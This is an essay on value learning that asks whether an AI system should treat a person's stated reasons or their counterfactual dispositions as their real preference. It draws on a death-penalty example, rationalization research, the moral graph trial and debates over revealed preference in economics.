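# Stated Reasons or Counterfactual Dispositions: What Value Learning Should Treat as a Person's Real Preference

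## The problem in one example

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems able to infer what people want from their choices, their words or other evidence. People usually have reasons for what they want, but what they want does not always depend on those reasons. Ben says he favours the death penalty for murder because it deters murder. A friend asks whether he would still favour it if it turned out to deter nobody, and Ben says that he would. The designers of an AI system that advises Ben have to decide what to treat as his real preference, given both his stated reason and his statement that he would hold the same view without it.

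Ben's support for the death penalty is a *value*, a lasting attitude for or against something, such as a policy, a practice or an outcome. Values can be moral, political or personal, like a fondness for early mornings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them never define values and use "preferences" in their place. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx gives a more definite account in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). He treats values as psychological facts and writes each one as an outcome paired with a number for how much the person cares about it.

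Deterrence is Ben's *stated reason*, the fact or principle a person gives when someone asks why they hold a value. His readiness to go on without it is a *counterfactual disposition*, meaning whether and how the value would change if a given fact or belief were different. The friend has heard only Ben's own prediction of that disposition, which could be wrong. Support without a belief in deterrence is fairly common in the United States. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Cerda, 2026) reports that 66% of adults favour the death penalty for murder and 59% say it does not deter serious crime, although *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) puts support at only 49%.

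### When new evidence arrives

Suppose Ben's state holds a referendum on replacing the death penalty with life imprisonment, and Ben asks an AI adviser how to vote. A week earlier, a large, careful study found that executions prevent no murders.

An adviser that models Ben's stated reason will treat his support for the death penalty as dependent on that reason. The reason no longer holds, so the adviser will tell him so and suggest that he vote for repeal. An adviser that models his disposition will probably mention the study too, but it will still suggest that he vote against repeal, because Ben has said he would favour the death penalty anyway.

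The two advisers would also disagree about questions that Ben has never raised. If he cares about deterrence, he should support other ways of preventing murders, such as hiring more detectives, and be willing to give up executions to fund them. If his support rests on something else, perhaps a conviction that murderers deserve to die, he may back harsh sentences that prevent no crimes. An AI has to make guesses like these all the time. As de Font-Reaulx points out, people never show their attitude to most of the outcomes they care about, so a system must predict those attitudes from the few it has seen. A mistake about why Ben supports executions would carry over into those predictions.

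The real evidence on deterrence is much less clear than the imagined study. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American research and concluded that it is not informative about whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the homicide rate, and that a lack of evidence favours neither side. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (Oliphant, 2022) compared four states that had halted executions with weighted averages of other states, constructed to resemble them. Homicides fell in all four, but by amounts that chance could explain. This is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but it does not rule out a small one. The Death Penalty Information Center, an American non-profit, nevertheless summarises the research under a heading that describes studies as "consistently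 debunk[ing]" the deterrence claim, which goes further than the 2012 report. An adviser that repeated this heading to Ben would overstate the evidence before it had considered what he wants.

The adviser also needs to know what Ben means by "It deters murder." The National Research Council committee held that the relevant question is whether execution deters more than the punishments a state would otherwise use, such as life without parole. The death penalty might well deter some killers compared with no punishment at all, but no more than life in prison would. Ben's claim would then be true in one sense but give him no reason to vote against repeal.

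### Ann and Ben

The adviser's difficulty comes from an old distinction. People give something *instrumental value* when they value it for what they believe it will bring about, and *intrinsic value* when they value it for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who takes no pleasure in being vaccinated but gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help.

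Instrumental values follow beliefs. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, works through a case in which someone wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Let her survival count as 1 and her death as 0. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it, giving the drug is worth 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Swap the two probabilities and withholding the drug comes out ahead, although the sister's life matters exactly as much as before. ("Terminal" is Yudkowsky's word for intrinsic.)

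One way to find where instrumental values stop is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example in which helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, until the only answer left is that it just is good. Philosophers in this tradition ask what is good in itself, whereas a value learner needs to know only what a given person treats as good in itself. But a value learner can still use a test proposed by G. E. Moore, which is to imagine a thing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. The friend's question to Ben is a rough version of this test that removes only one consequence.

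The simplest arithmetic for such a case has two terms:

*total value = intrinsic part + part resting on the fact*

Like Ben, his neighbour Ann favours the death penalty and says that it deters murder. The numbers for both are invented.

| | Intrinsic part | Part resting on deterrence | Total today | Total if deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

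Today Ann and Ben hold the same view equally strongly and give the same reason for it. If the fact they cite does not hold, Ann's support for the policy disappears, while Ben's falls by a sixth. The adviser that went by stated reasons would have been right about Ann and wrong about Ben. An adviser that assumed everybody was like Ben would leave Ann voting for a policy she no longer supported.

The same calculation works for evidence that only weakens the belief, if we suppose that the part of a person's support resting on deterrence shrinks in proportion to their confidence in it. If a disputed study halves that confidence, Ann's score drops to 3 and Ben's to 5.5. Whether either of them switches depends on how they score the alternative. If both give life imprisonment a 4, Ann switches while she still half believes in deterrence, and Ben never switches. But if Ben gave life imprisonment a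 5.5, losing all confidence in deterrence would make him switch too, even though most of his support is intrinsic. The question "Would you favour it anyway?" therefore needs to specify the alternative.

Ben's 5 may also not be entirely "intrinsic". It includes everything that does not rest on deterrence, and some of that may rest on other beliefs, such as the belief that courts rarely convict the innocent. De Font-Reaulx gives a fuller formula that adds a term for each further outcome the person thinks the policy affects.

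Most existing value-learning methods would have trouble detecting any of this. The best known is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goals that would explain a person's observed behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), define the problem as recovering a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is for the agent, from behaviour that they assume to be optimal. Developers have since used the idea to train chatbots. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that writing a good answer, unlike winning a game, has no built-in score, so developers learn one from human data, often from people's choices between two answers.

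Different combinations of wants and beliefs can lead to the same act. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies or, in de Font-Reaulx's example, may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Ann and Ben have voted the same way in every election so far. A system that had only their votes would assign them the same reward function, and the difference between them would not show until deterrence failed.

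### Three questions that look like one

The claim that deterrence is Ann's "real" reason but not Ben's could be about what caused their values, what would change them, or what an AI ought to act on. It can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

The causal question is what brought the value about. A stated reason may have had no part in it. *Rationalization* is giving a reason after the fact, often sincerely, that did not produce the judgment or act. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who dismiss his ideas about superintelligence because he has no PhD. He suspects that the ideas had already struck them as science fiction, and that if he had the degree they would ask for a tenured post instead. Some scholars think that most talk about capital punishment is rationalization. *The heart has its reasons* quotes Ellsworth and Gross, who concluded in 1994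 that the attitude determines the reasons and not the other way round. But a survey by Tyler and Weber, *Support for the Death Penalty; Instrumental Response to Crime, or Symbolic Attitude?* (1982), found that practical concern about crime did influence support, though less than symbolic concerns did.

The sums for Ann and Ben can be used to answer only the predictive question, which is what would change the value from now on. They are compatible with almost any history of how Ann and Ben came to hold their values. Ben may have come to favour the death penalty at twenty because of a study on deterrence, and then defended it so often that evidence against deterrence would now barely change his view. Ann may have picked up her view from her parents before she had heard of deterrence, and decided since then that only lives saved could justify an execution, so the same evidence could end her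 support.

Even careful writers confuse the two. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky recommends asking "Would you do X if Y?" to work out where our values came from. This uses a prediction about what someone would do to infer the history of their values, and with Ann and Ben it would give the wrong history. He does warn that the exercise is error-prone and that badly chosen dilemmas mislead.

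There is also the normative question of what an AI ought to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, which move the person who does it. Roughly, normative reasons favour an act in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, while motivating reasons are those that the agent takes to favour it and that guide the agent in acting. Knowing everything about what moves a person does not settle how to treat them. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it does their health next to no harm. We know why this person values smoking and that they would not smoke without the false belief, yet he leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Ann is in the same position on the day before she hears about the study. She wants the death penalty,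 but would not want it if she knew what her adviser knows. The adviser can tell her, but it cannot do so for every belief behind every value she holds, and sometimes it will have to act before she has had time to think.

Researchers and philosophers have given four main answers to the normative question:

- An AI should go by the reasons people give, which, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a bare ranking of options leaves out.
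- An AI should go by what people choose or would choose, whatever they say about why; Smart and colleagues trace today's standard training methods to this idea, which economists call revealed preference.
- An AI should go by what people would want if they had true beliefs and reasoned soundly, so that the smoker's wish for a cigarette would carry little weight.
- An AI should model each value together with the beliefs that support it, and so record Ann as 0 + 6 and Ben as 5 + 1 where a simpler system would enter 6 for both.

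## The case for trusting the reasons people give

An adviser that relied on Ben's stated reasons would have told him to vote for repeal, which he did not want. Defenders of stated reasons can admit this, and also that speakers are often wrong about what produced their values. Their case rests on how listeners can use a reason and what speakers commit to by giving one.

### What a reason adds to a choice

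Suppose a legislator in Ann and Ben's state proposes extending the death penalty to drug traffickers. Ann has never voted on anything like this, so her reason for supporting the death penalty is a better guide to her view than her voting record. If she favours executing murderers because it deters murder, she will probably want to know whether executing traffickers would deter trafficking. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die will ask whether traffickers deserve it too, and may decide that they don't, whatever the effect on the drug trade.

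*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the general argument that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a system that does not model this process is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways people would endorse.

A reason is also easier to adapt to someone else's situation. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) imagines a peanut lover recommending cookies to a friend with a peanut allergy. If the peanut lover just says "Eat these cookies!", the friend could follow the advice and be seriously harmed. If he says he eats them for the peanuts, the friend knows to avoid them.

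All this assumes that the stated reason guides the speaker's judgment in new cases. Ann's reason does, but Ben's mostly doesn't, so defenders of stated reasons need to say more about his case.

### Answering for a reason

The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people do not usually learn their own attitudes by observing themselves. When a friend asks Ben whether he favours the death penalty, Ben thinks about murder and punishment rather than about himself. By answering, he makes up his mind and becomes answerable for the result in a way that no observer of him could be. Moran calls this avowing an attitude, and contrasts it with attributing one to yourself on evidence. For example, a patient might accept from her therapist that she resents a dead parent while seeing nothing in the parent's conduct to resent. She may be right, but she knows of her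 resentment only from evidence, as another person could.

Moran's distinction applies to Ben's statement that he would favour the death penalty even if it deterred nobody. He may be predicting his own behaviour, because he knows he is stubborn and doubts a study would change his mind. Or he may be taking a position, in which case he should be able to say what would justify executions that save no lives. A defender of stated reasons would have the adviser ask him for that justification. If Ben replies that murderers deserve to die, he has given a second reason, which the adviser can use. If he has no reply, the adviser has learned something about his habits, but it is not obvious that the adviser should treat those habits as his view.

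The philosopher Victoria McGeer, in work including *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), offers an explanation for why such statements become reliable. People describe their own minds and also regulate their behaviour to fit their descriptions. A woman who tells her colleagues that she cares about punctuality has given them a standard to hold her to, and she will tend to arrive on time partly because she said so. Even if her statement was inaccurate when she made it, it could be accurate a year later.

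The psychologists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier reach a similar conclusion in a commentary published with Cushman's article. They argue that people produce reasons mainly to protect their reputations. But a reason protects a reputation only if listeners expect the speaker to stick to it, and people who abandon their stated reasons lose credibility. On this account, even a reason someone invented to look good has some influence on what they do next.

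Respect for the speaker is another reason to take stated reasons seriously. Suppose the adviser concludes from Ben's browsing that he supports executions because crime frightens him, and plans its advice around that fear without telling him. Ben cannot contest a diagnosis he hasn't heard, and even if it is correct, the adviser is managing him when it could be talking to him. Two other commentators on Cushman, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, point out that when someone defends a conclusion with their real reason for holding it, a listener can dispute the conclusion, the reason, or whether the reason supports the conclusion. Ben can challenge the adviser in the same ways if it tells him its own reasons.

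The argument from respect is a better guide to conversation than to prediction. It gives the adviser good reason to raise the deterrence study with Ben and hear him out, but it does not show that he will vote as his stated reason implies. An adviser that must act before it can speak to him still has to guess how he would vote.

### How an invented reason can be useful

Cushman's article addresses rationalization, which looks like the hardest case for trusting the reasons people give. He argues in four steps that the invented reasons often serve a purpose.

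Cushman defines reasoning as predicting the consequences of possible acts and choosing the one that best satisfies your desires. Much of what people do comes instead from instinct, habit or social norms, which prompt an act directly. The acts they prompt are still usually useful, because natural selection shaped the instincts, past rewards shaped the habits, and cultural evolution shaped the norms.

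Dispositions contain information that the person may not know explicitly. Someone who recoils from snakes by instinct may have no idea that snakes are dangerous. The instinct exists because snakes killed people who did not recoil.

Rationalization recovers this information. The person asks what beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, which Cushman writes as an application of Bayes' rule:

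*P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)*

An explanation is credible to the extent that it would have led to the act and was plausible beforehand. Suppose that before meeting a snake, a woman thinks snakes have a 0.2 probability of being dangerous and 0.8 of being harmless. She thinks she would recoil with probability 0.9 from a dangerous animal and 0.1 from a harmless one. After she recoils, multiplying these probabilities gives the two explanations scores of 0.18 and 0.08, so her confidence that snakes are dangerous rises to about 0.69. The theory that snakes shoot crossbows (Cushman's example) would explain the recoil equally well, but it was so improbable beforehand that it remains improbable. This is the same calculation as inverse reinforcement learning, except that the person performs it on her own behaviour.

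Finally, she adopts the belief and reasons with it. Cushman's best illustration is from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for infants, though Fijians do not know this in detail. A mother who says she avoids a fish because it is dangerous is mistaken about her reason, since she was following custom. But she is right that it is dangerous, and she can now draw conclusions that the custom does not cover, such as that she should not feed it to a sick relative.

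If Cushman is right, a stated reason can be wrong about why a person acted and still be a fair guide to what they will do, because they have begun to use it. How far people adopt the reasons they invent is uncertain. Cushman concedes that the standard experiments find small effects, in one case a shift of 0.06 on a six-point scale, but he points out that experimenters usually trick people into arbitrary choices, from which they have nothing to learn.

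The argument gives Ben's reason less support than the Fijian mother's. People who ate toxic fish fell ill, so the danger could shape the custom. Nobody who supports or opposes executions gets comparable feedback about their effect on the murder rate, and the National Research Council could not determine that effect from decades of data. If Ben inferred from his gut feeling that executions must deter murder, he would be treating the feeling as evidence of something that could not have shaped it. Cushman himself warns that what was fit for the past may be unfit for the present, and that biological fitness is not the same as being morally right.

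The main objection in the published commentaries is that most rationalization does not work this way. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe Dana, whose newsagent gives her $20 in change when he owes her $1. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp paper last week anyway, so she keeps the money. She would have thought it plainly wrong if another customer had done the same. Dana finds her reasons before she acts and uses them to justify keeping the money, but self-interest determines which reasons she finds. If someone refutes one, she will find another, because the real basis of her judgment was never under discussion.

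Cushman accepts that this happens. In his reply, he distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which makes a person's conduct look better and generally worsens their reasoning, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves it. He leaves open whether the same mental mechanism produces both.

The distinction saves his theory about what rationalization is for, but a value learner also has to know which kind it is being given, and it can't tell from the wording of a reason. In Dana's case, the adviser could check by asking whether her reason also applies to the other customer. If she won't apply it to anyone else, it is useless for predicting her judgment of new cases, and such predictions were the original argument for collecting her reason.

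### Alignment proposals built on reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems model a human decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as fairness or safety, then weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. Ben might rate execution above life imprisonment because it gives murderers what they deserve, but below it because it risks killing an innocent man. A single score for each option would hide both judgments, as well as the possibility that he cannot weigh one against the other. The model allows for that possibility by leaving some options unranked.

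The paper argues that reasons can serve as justifications even if, as some psychological theories hold, they typically do not cause behaviour. That is enough if the aim is to build systems that act on justified grounds. The paper also proposes that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people affected, rather than simply carry out whatever a user's reasons imply.

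Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went further and collected reasons from the public. They use "value" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the criteria a person attends to when choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only quietness counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cares about beyond getting dinner. By this definition "it deters murder" would not count either, though an interviewer would start from it.

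In their trial, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, interviewed the participants. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good it was meant to protect, or asked about a time the participant had lived by it or someone they admired who did. It then wrote up the answers as a "values card", a title with a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.

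Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one card to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context it applied to. The resulting network is the *moral graph*. The researchers found the leading card for a context with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a card more credit for beating cards that have beaten others.

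Edelman and Klingefjord (2023), in *OpenAI x DFT*, first reported the trial of 500 Americans, who were chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder", and 89% thought their card ended up in a fair place. Participants whose first messages sounded ideological were as likely as the rest to say that their cards expressed what they cared about. The process scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two comparison exercises in which people voted on one another's written statements, a method that had earlier produced principles like "The AI should be fun."

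One result suggests that the graph can pick out relevant experience. Among 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, that card rose to the top of the PageRank order, while a simple vote count would have moved it slightly down.

These results show that people liked the process and endorsed its output, but not that the cards describe how participants choose, because the trial did not compare anyone's card with their later decisions. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that its biases could have influenced the results. Experiments on invented reasons have also found that people can endorse reasons that were never theirs. The test of whether cards carry over to new situations is ambiguous too. Participants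 picked cards from other people's scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the times they saw them), which could mean that the cards generalise well or that they are agreeable enough to suit almost any scenario.

The 2024 paper left training a model on the graph to later work. The undated project list in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* describes a larger, synthetic graph and an open-source model to be trained on it as work in progress. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) places the moral graph in a wider programme of "thick models of value" and defends it as a way to get past blanket statements such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life". Criticism of preferences has also spread beyond its original authors. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, questions the assumption that aligning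 a machine with preferences aligns it with values.

### Insincere, acceptable and borrowed reasons

Some people lie about their reasons. A landlord who opposes new flats because they would lower his rents may tell a planning meeting that he is worried about traffic. A defender of stated reasons would hold him to that reason. If the developer solves the traffic problem, the landlord has to withdraw his objection or give another, and his neighbours will notice if he keeps changing it. This works because he has an audience. In a private conversation with an AI adviser, he has less to lose by changing his story, although he has less cause to invent a story at all; Altay and Mercier cite experiments in which people felt less need to rationalize their private actions. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that their interviews resist slogans from well-meaning participants, and they leave malicious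 participants to other safeguards.

Sincere reasons can also depend a good deal on what other people will accept. *When Rituals Fail*, a paper that reviews theories of rationalization, traces this idea to early psychoanalysis, which held that people unconsciously supply respectable justifications for impulses they could not admit to. Asking people for reasons can even change what they choose. Altay and Mercier describe a study by Briley and colleagues (2000) in which a request for reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both shifts matched local ideas of a good justification.

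So if the adviser asks Ben to justify his vote, he may vote differently. A defender of stated reasons can reply that the vote he is prepared to justify better reflects what he stands for. That is plausible for capital punishment, where Ben is helping to decide what the state does to other people and owes them an explanation. It is much less plausible for his choice of holiday, where he might give up a trip he would enjoy because he wants to sound sensible.

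People also pick up some reasons from a campaign or a party without thinking much about them. The moral graph guards against these by asking what people attend to in a certain kind of choice. People can repeat a slogan after hearing it once, but they can describe what they attend to only if they have made such choices. However, most people have never made a choice about the death penalty, apart from voting. The interviews on abortion avoided this problem by asking how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl, and participants who disagree about abortion law can agree about that. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about the law, and Ben's adviser needs to know how he wants to vote.

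Borrowing a reason is not a fault in itself. Cushman compares culture to a bread recipe, since a child who worked out baking from first principles would make a worse loaf than an apprentice who copied a baker. On McGeer's account, a borrowed reason becomes a person's own once they regulate themselves by it. Ben may have taken the deterrence argument from a talk-radio host and still have made it his own, if he now checks his view of executions against it. But he says he would favour executions even if they deterred no one, which suggests that he has not made the argument his own.

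## The case for trusting what people would choose

If Ben's stated reason is a poor guide to his vote, his adviser could disregard it and look at what he does. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, the psychologist Tom Stafford imagines someone who keeps talking about composers and concertos, although his Spotify account shows that he played Taylor Swift for 847 hours last year. His talk of concertos expresses a *stated preference*, which a person reports in words, including in answer to a hypothetical question. His listening record shows a *revealed preference*, which an observer infers from a person's actual choices.

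Ben has the same record as Ann, a series of votes for the death penalty. Economists have argued since 1938 about what we can learn from people's choices, and their dispute helps explain how an accurate record can still leave out what the adviser needs.

### Samuelson's programme

In the 1930s economists explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction buyers got from them, though most thought nobody could measure it. In a 1938 paper, Paul Samuelson hoped to rid the theory of consumer behaviour of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes) by using only what an observer can see. If a shopper could have afforded one basket of goods but bought another, the observer infers that she preferred the one she bought (Yasgur 2011, *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*).

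Samuelson needed a rule to connect one purchase to the next. Economists call it the weak axiom of revealed preference, and it says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y must not also reveal a preference for y over x. Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and a shopper with $10 buys four loaves and three cheeses. She could have bought six loaves and two cheeses for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next week bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and she spends $14 on six loaves and two cheeses. The first basket would have cost only $11, so she has now revealed the opposite preference and broken the axiom.

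Revealed preference theory grew into a practical method. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how Houthakker showed in 1950 that slightly stronger rules about choices yield everything the older utility theory implied about demand. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict others. Inverse reinforcement learning works in much the same way, and it is attractive for value learning for the same reason, since it can learn that a shopper likes cheese even if she doesn't know why she does.

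### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the programme in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In Yasgur's account, Sen asked what could justify the weak axiom. If unchanged preferences lie behind the shopper's choices, those choices should be consistent with one another. But if "preference" is only a name for what she chose, there is no reason she should not choose differently next week. So the weak axiom made sense only if Samuelson assumed the mental states he had hoped to do without.

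Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, added that the method makes everybody look selfish by definition. An observer who sees someone choose x declares that they prefer x and gives x a higher number, labelled "utility". If their choices are consistent, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant will all appear to be maximising their own utility. Sen concluded that the approach assumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence of what people prefer, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

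Economists expect a single ranking to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual behaviour. Sen wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool." He distinguished *sympathy*, where other people's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, where you act because you think something is wrong, whatever the effect on your own welfare. One of Ben's neighbours might vote for repeal because news of executions makes her ill, and another because he thinks executions are wrong, though the news doesn't upset him. Their votes so far don't distinguish them, but if the state stopped publicising executions, the first might lose interest in the subject and the second would not.

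In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) generalised his earlier objection to the weak axiom. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she politely takes nothing. If the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Adding the orange seems to reverse her preference between the apple and nothing, so a system given only her choices would classify her as inconsistent. But she is following the same rule of manners both times, by not taking the last piece of fruit.

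A choice can also suggest a firmer preference than the person has. Yasgur describes extracting a preference from someone who cannot rank two options by threatening them with a third that is much worse than either. They will choose, but the choice doesn't show that they judged one option better than the other. A referendum puts milder pressure on a voter torn between retribution and the risk of killing an innocent man, and it counts his "no" the same as Ben's.

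### What the chooser believed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks revealed preference theory is untenable for a simpler reason. As with the shopper's can of anchovies, we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believed. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) borrows an example from Francesco Guala. Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed.

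Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election, which no individual voter decides. A person's past vote helps predict their next one only to the extent that it shows what they think of the new candidates' policies and personalities. For the same reason, Ben's old votes are a poor guide to his view on executing drug traffickers.

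The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) is the most developed recent defence of revealed preference. Thoma accepts that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Tony thought only one of the two pizzerias was open, so as he saw it, he was not choosing between them. An economist who describes his options that way can still treat his preference as a pattern in his choices, without making claims about his motives.

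Beck quotes the two conditions that Thoma sets for such descriptions. They must fit what the person believes about each act and its consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. They must also include any perceived feature if, in some situation, the person would choose differently depending on whether they believed it was present. In Thoma's example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An economist will think her inconsistent unless they list "tea before an important meeting" as a separate option from "tea".

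Thoma thinks this method has the advantage of not committing economists to a particular psychology. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), she argues that the level of detail at which a person's choices form a stable pattern may not be the level at which it makes sense to attribute mental states to that person. She proposes that economists find the pattern first and then ask what mental states best explain it. Ben's adviser could likewise find out what affects his vote before forming a theory of why.

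Beck replies that Thoma is still relying on motives and has only renamed them. If believing that a meeting is coming changes what the woman drinks, the obvious explanation is that she cares about being calm at meetings, so an economist who looks for features that change her choices is looking for what she cares about. This seems right to methodologists who want economics to explain choices as well as predict them, but a value learner can use Thoma's second condition whether Beck or Thoma is right about the word "preference". In the capital punishment case, the learner can use it to check whether "execution that deters" and "execution that does not deter" are different options for Ann and for Ben, which is what the friend was trying to find out.

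### Why past choices are not enough

Even when an observer knows what people believe, their choices can be a bad guide to what is good for them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely:

- The choice is passive, as when an employee stays with whatever pension contribution the employer set.
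- The options are complex.
- The person has little experience of choices of that kind.
- Third parties are marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Ben's referendum meets at least two of these conditions, since he has never had to sentence anybody and both sides will advertise.

Even if Ben were an expert voting in perfect quiet, his past choices could not show his counterfactual disposition. They are evidence of what he wanted given what he believed, and he has believed in deterrence every time he has voted. Beck makes a similar point with Thoma's coffee drinker. Suppose an economist observes her only on days without important meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit every choice the economist has seen, but it will wrongly predict her choice on the day of a board meeting.

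A patient adviser could look for choices in which Ann's belief about deterrence varied. If she has voted to execute contract killers but not people who kill in a rage, and she thinks only the first group can be deterred, her votes are some evidence that deterrence matters to her. The evidence is weak, because she may also think contract killers deserve a worse punishment. It would be stronger if she had doubted deterrence for a few years and voted differently during that time. Most people's records contain no such evidence, so the adviser will usually have to ask, as the friend did.

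Ben's answer, "I'd favour it anyway", is a stated preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret people's answers about options they cannot actually choose between: as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind. Under either interpretation, Ben has not chosen between executions that deter and executions that don't. Hausman makes the same point against economists who define preferences by hypothetical choices, since a hypothetical choice is a prediction of what someone would choose. Ben's answer and his stated reason are both things he said, so the principle that actions speak louder than words is no reason to trust the answer more.

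Economists have measured how far such answers can stray from what people do when money is involved. To value things that nobody sells, such as a clean lake, they ask people what they would pay. The answers tend to exceed what people actually pay, a difference economists call *hypothetical bias*. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies that had used the same method to obtain both figures. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, equivalent to saying $13.50 and then paying $10, though some ratios were far higher. The bias was smaller in studies that asked people to make a choice, and there was weak evidence that it was larger for public goods.

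An adviser can't correct Ben's answer by dividing it by 1.35, because the studies concern payment. They don't show whether people exaggerate how firmly they would hold a moral view or how readily they would give it up. Ben might overstate his firmness because it sounds principled, or overstate his willingness to change his mind if his friends admire open-mindedness. The results do suggest that the adviser would learn more by asking him to choose between two specific ballot measures than by asking in general whether he would still be in favour.

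### Wanting as what makes a difference

Someone who thinks Ben's real preference lies in his dispositions can treat all this as a problem of evidence. Ben has a disposition about the death penalty before anyone finds a good way to test it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. On this view, what a person wants is whatever makes a difference to their attitudes and choices. According to Hausman, Guala holds a version of this view, treating preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and that committees, animals and robots can have as well as people. Hausman accepts this but insists that in humans the dispositions are mental.

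The view resembles an account of causation, summarised by Beck, in which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. If an intervention removed the belief in deterrence and changed nothing else, Ann would switch to any alternative she scores between 0 and 6, and Ben only to one he scores between 5 and 6. Deterrence meets Thoma's condition for both of them, because some possible choice would depend on it, but the range of alternatives for which it matters is six times as wide for Ann.

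The best argument for the dispositional view comes from taking Ben's case to an extreme. If no news about deterrence could change what he felt or did about the death penalty, and he mentioned it only when someone asked him for a reason, it is hard to say what his caring about deterrence would consist in. A defender of stated reasons could answer that Ben is still accountable for what he said. But if his friends hold him to his reason and he gives way, the reason has made a difference, so it counts on the dispositional view too. If he just finds another reason instead, the adviser would be unwise to rely on the first.

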